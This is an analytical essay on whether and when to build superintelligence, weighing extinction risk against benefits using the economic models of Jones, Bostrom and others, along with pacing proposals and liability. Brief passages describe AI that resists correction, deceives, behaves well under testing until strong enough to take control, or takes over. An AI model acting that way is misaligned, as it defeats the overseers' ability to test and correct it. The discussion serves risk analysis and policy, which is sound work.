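Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a message in which Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, and people who already find the danger convincing are more likely to take safety jobs. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade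 Research published with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent and Neel Nanda at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

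People outside the companies give lower numbers on average, but they know less about unreleased systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than company staff. That could be because company staff have better information or because they have a stake in the product. Outsiders could more easily judge how much each explanation matters if companies released the data behind their staff's beliefs. Christiano said that three METR researchers spent weeks with Anthropic's private data and reached a conclusion close to his own about accelerating AI research, but could not publish the results.

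## Weighing the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Two people who agreed on the probability of extinction could still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because one might value the benefits more than the other. Economists have a method for weighing benefits against a risk of death, which governments already use to decide how much money to spend on small reductions in that risk, such as from safer roads and cleaner air.

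### The greatest risk worth accepting

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. The value of a year of life, v, is therefore about 6 years of consumption.

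Suppose AI either kills everyone at once, with probability δ, or makes everyone richer. Let g be the utility people gain from the higher consumption, in the same units as v. A year of life is worth v without AI. With AI it is worth v + g if people survive and nothing if they don't, so the gamble is worth taking if

(1 − δ) × (v + g) > v

The greatest risk worth accepting is therefore

δ = g / (v + g)

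The size of g depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Multiplying consumption by ten adds ln 10, or 2.3, so the limit is 2.3/8.3, or about 28 per cent.

Many economists assume that the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today and 6.9 at ten times today's consumption, so g is 0.9 and the limit falls to about 13 per cent. Even unlimited wealth could raise utility only to 7, which gives a limit of 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

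In this model, longer lives matter much more than greater wealth because extra years of life, unlike extra dollars, do not diminish in value. If AI also doubles lifespans, survivors get twice as many years, each worth v + g. The limit becomes 1 − v/(2(v + g)). With a risk aversion of 2, this is 1 − 6/13.8, or about 57 per cent.

| Utility and consumption | Limit with today's lifespans | Limit with doubled lifespans |
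|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, ten times the consumption | 28% | 64% |
| Risk aversion of 2, ten times the consumption | 13% | 57% |
| Risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption | 14% | 57% |

These figures are illustrations. They count only people now alive and assume that the benefits arrive at once and reach everyone. The limit on acceptable risk also varies between people, since poor people gain more from extra money. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much as the average American could accept a risk of 26 per cent for a tenfold increase, twice the average American's limit.

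Jones's own, more detailed model gives lower limits. It allows for economic growth without AI, gives less weight to later years and counts people not yet born. With a risk aversion of 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the decision. In a simpler version of Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year for as long as people run it. If it also carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, people with logarithmic utility should run it for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that period would be one in three. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should switch it off immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

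All these calculations treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, which would lower the limits.

### Paying to make the gamble safer

Growiec and Prettner are more cautious than Jones. In their model, a planner deciding for humanity would often rather not develop AI that can replace all human labour if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. Unlimited utility from wealth can reverse this result, as in Jones's model. But their basic measure of welfare includes only consumption and humanity's survival, not longer individual lives, which raise Jones's limits so much.

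They also count a danger that Jones leaves out. An AI's aims might be harmful from the start, or they might start out good, then go wrong and resist correction. If each problem had a 10 per cent chance, the total risk would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.

According to Growiec and Prettner, explosive growth requires people to hand over important decisions to AI, because waiting for human approval would slow the economy. If they are right, people can't have the fastest growth and keep control. The conflict is weaker for medicine, since a cure found by a closely supervised AI would save as many lives as one found by an AI that ran the economy.

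Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much it would be worth spending to make the technology safer, assuming that someone will build it anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent.

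How much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 per cent.

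Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending would reduce the risk, so the average is much less reliable than the general point that a small risk to everyone justifies a large expense.

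This does not contradict the high limits in his earlier work, because it can be sensible to accept a risk and still pay a great deal to reduce it, as when a patient agrees to a dangerous operation but pays more for a better surgeon.

### The best time to build it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same comparison with surgery, because people are already dying of other causes, about 170,000 of them a day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if

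(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

so the risk can be as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk. The calculation compares building now with never building, and values the thousandth year of life as highly as the next one. His later models drop both assumptions. The most useful one asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk today is p, safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, and people's yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, the best delay in years is

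t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

A result of zero or less means waiting does not help. The table applies the formula using Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 per year.

| Risk if built today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

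Long delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace, so that each year of waiting removes a useful part of the risk. A short delay is enough when safety improves very quickly. If it improves very slowly, waiting is pointless because people die in the meantime and the risk hardly falls.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, when researchers can test that system and use it to help with the work. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

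People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so developing superintelligence early suits them better than it suits healthy young people. Bostrom therefore thinks a policy that gives priority to the worst off should accept shorter delays.

Critics object to what the calculation omits. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to use a technically correct calculation about life-years as a vague reason to go faster, although it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. A reply defended studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means the 97 per cent figure can't guide policy, because it covers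 only part of the question.

### Future people and distant years

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further away they are, greatly weakens the case for haste. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, most of a 1,400-year life counts for almost nothing. In Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. But if life after superintelligence were also far better than life now, discounting could favour an earlier start, because impatient people would want the better life sooner.

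Counting future generations usually makes the answer more cautious, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, even if AI brings unlimited wealth. But this reverses if AI also lowers the death rate. The table gives his limits on acceptable risk for unlimited wealth and a risk aversion of 2.

| Effect of AI on deaths | Ordinary discounting | Very little discounting |
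|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Death rate halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

The 91 per cent figure depends on births continuing at the same rate. Fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting, the additional people outweigh almost everything else. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year, so doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. But if Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would leave room for fewer births. The total number of years lived would stay the same, so on this view longer lives would not justify any additional risk.

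Counting future people also changes the main drawback of waiting. If only people now alive count, it is that some will die before the cures arrive. Once humanity's long future counts, it is the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against such dangers. If together they had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity should keep waiting as long as each year of delay raised its chance of surviving superintelligence by more than about 0.1 per cent.

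People can support large safety budgets without accepting such arguments. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices that democratic governments can't ask of people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more than governments do now. Jones's second paper supports this view, because its figure of 15.8 per cent gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the figure to 29.5 per cent.

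### What a year of delay costs

Companies and governments mostly decide whether to develop superintelligence somewhat faster or slower, and seldom choose between building it immediately and never building it. It therefore helps to work out what would be lost by delaying one year.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, and it would be worth that loss if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

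This is a high estimate of the loss, since trials take years and cures reach only some patients. If earlier cures would have saved only half of those who died, the threshold would be under 0.4 points. It would also be lower if the cures added a couple of decades to each life instead of many centuries, since the average person would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction.

The same figures show a problem with Bostrom's formula, which assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. That rate gives an average of 40 years left to live, but most people die in old age, and the actual annual death rate is less than a third as high. His formula therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

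A year's delay is worthwhile under some published risk estimates but not under others. The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent. If only people now alive count, removing even all of that risk would not justify losing 62 million lives to the delay. The median AI expert puts the risk at 3 per cent, so a year's delay would have to remove a quarter of it to be worthwhile. People therefore disagree about delay largely because they disagree about the size of the risk and how much researchers could reduce it in a year.

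Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly lower the chance of disaster. By the estimate above, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If his 10 to 25 per cent chance of disaster were all a chance of extinction, that would mean removing between 6 and 15 per cent of the risk. A great reduction would easily exceed this, but he gives no figure.

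Amodei also explains why he now supports a slowdown that he thought made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, so he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve. Bostrom likewise thinks extra time is more useful once researchers have something realistic to study, but he would save most of that time for a later stage.

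### Proposals for going slower

The July employees' letter called on the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is less than a slowdown, and even someone who opposes slowing down now could support it, because governments that can't check what companies are doing can't act quickly if the evidence gets worse.

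The week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published detailed suggestions for American rules in *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Rule | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop improving the strongest models for a time | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can prepare training data in advance and use it when the rule ends |
| Reserve computing power | At least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | It gains most of its time while systems are still fairly weak |
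| Restrict AI in AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap the risk | Outside assessors must put each company's existential risk below 1 per cent a month | It depends on the assessors' skill and independence |

The group would start with the temporary stop and move towards the risk cap as assessors improved. Publishing the safety research is meant to discourage cheating, because a company that used the reserved computing power to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors.

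To show how a cap might work, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all programming to surpassing top experts at nearly everything. In this example, the chance of an AI takeover is 75 per cent without the cap and about 40 per cent with it. By the calculation above, that reduction would justify many years of delay, and one a tenth as large would still justify several.

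A monthly cap on risk has to be set carefully because the risk accumulates. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the total risk would reach 40 per cent after 17 months and 64 per cent after 34. Halving the speed of development doubles the number of months, so it lowers the total risk only if it more than halves the monthly risk. The AI Futures Project admits that even 1 per cent is enormous, and contrasts it with the American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

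Progress on these ideas was uneven in 2026. In September, Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, which gives outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. The next step, a common limit on the speed of companies in democratic countries, needs government support because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI had already delayed large training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, but it did so to repair its own security.

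Existing laws deal more with safety practices than with the speed of AI development. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models.

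### Competition, China and concentrated power

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. Companies also receive much of the profit from going faster but bear only a tiny part of the risk, because a catastrophe would kill everyone else too. Jones therefore doubts that the companies' own choices will produce a good result, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

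The leading company could use its lead to work on safety, which Bostrom considers the least dangerous kind of pause. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, far short of Amodei's year or two.

The same problem arises between countries. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could overtake them, perhaps with less concern for safety. The AI Futures Project replies that American restraint would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could also steal American companies' methods. This argument is convincing while China is behind, but it would fail if China took the lead. The group's own example still includes a 40 per cent risk, because it requires the United States to stay ahead.

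An international agreement could avoid the race, but each side would fear the other was cheating. Bostrom suggests a short, limited agreement in which both countries stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Enforcing a longer pause could concentrate power dangerously. Bostrom warns that a government might stop civilian work but exempt its military, and that a global enforcement system could become totalitarian. The AI Futures Project worries that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, which is harder to do with a rule that reserves the same share of computing power everywhere. Racing can also concentrate power, since the winner might be able to overpower everyone else. Controls on whoever holds the power therefore matter in both a pause and a race.

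A pause could also fail to make anyone safer. If chips and methods kept improving while a ban stopped companies from training new models, AI might advance suddenly when the ban ended, and people would have had no chance to adapt to the steps in between. The pause could also become permanent, and people would lose all the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom fears that officials would put off the launch each time it came near.

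Amodei's proposal avoids part of this because it would not halt training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Fewer benefits would also be lost, since existing models could continue to help medical researchers. But the proposal makes it easier for companies to argue that they have already taken enough time.

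### Damage that money can repair

Harm to digital infrastructure has to be counted differently from extinction because people survive to repair the damage. If a botnet did $300 billion of damage and only Americans paid for it, each would pay about $900. Avoiding a 10 per cent chance of that loss would be worth about $90 per person, compared with $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death. A long blackout would do more harm than this calculation suggests because some people would die, but most outages are much closer to ordinary business losses than to extinction.

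A society can accept some risk of repairable damage in return for faster growth or earlier cures, provided that whoever causes the damage pays for it. Legal liability makes a developer compensate its victims, which gives the developer a reason to prevent harm. Insurance spreads losses that would ruin a single firm, and insurers can charge less to customers who keep good backups.

Liability and insurance both work poorly for very large losses. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a $300 billion claim deters a $10 billion company little more than a $10 billion claim would. Insurers also limit what they pay, because one failure that affects many policyholders produces thousands of claims at once. Governments could require developers to hold more insurance or contribute to a common fund, but someone would still have to cover the worst losses. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left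 to compensate or to hear the claim.

Staged release also suits harms that can be repaired, just as releasing a software update in stages limits the damage from a faulty file. It is much less reliable for a system that might behave well until it is strong enough to take control.

In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same throughout testing, a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass five tests in a row 33 per cent of the time. A system with a 10 per cent risk would do so 59 per cent of the time, so five passes hardly distinguish the two. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. Such tests could therefore stop the most dangerous systems, but a developer would need much better evidence to show that the remaining risk was small enough to accept.
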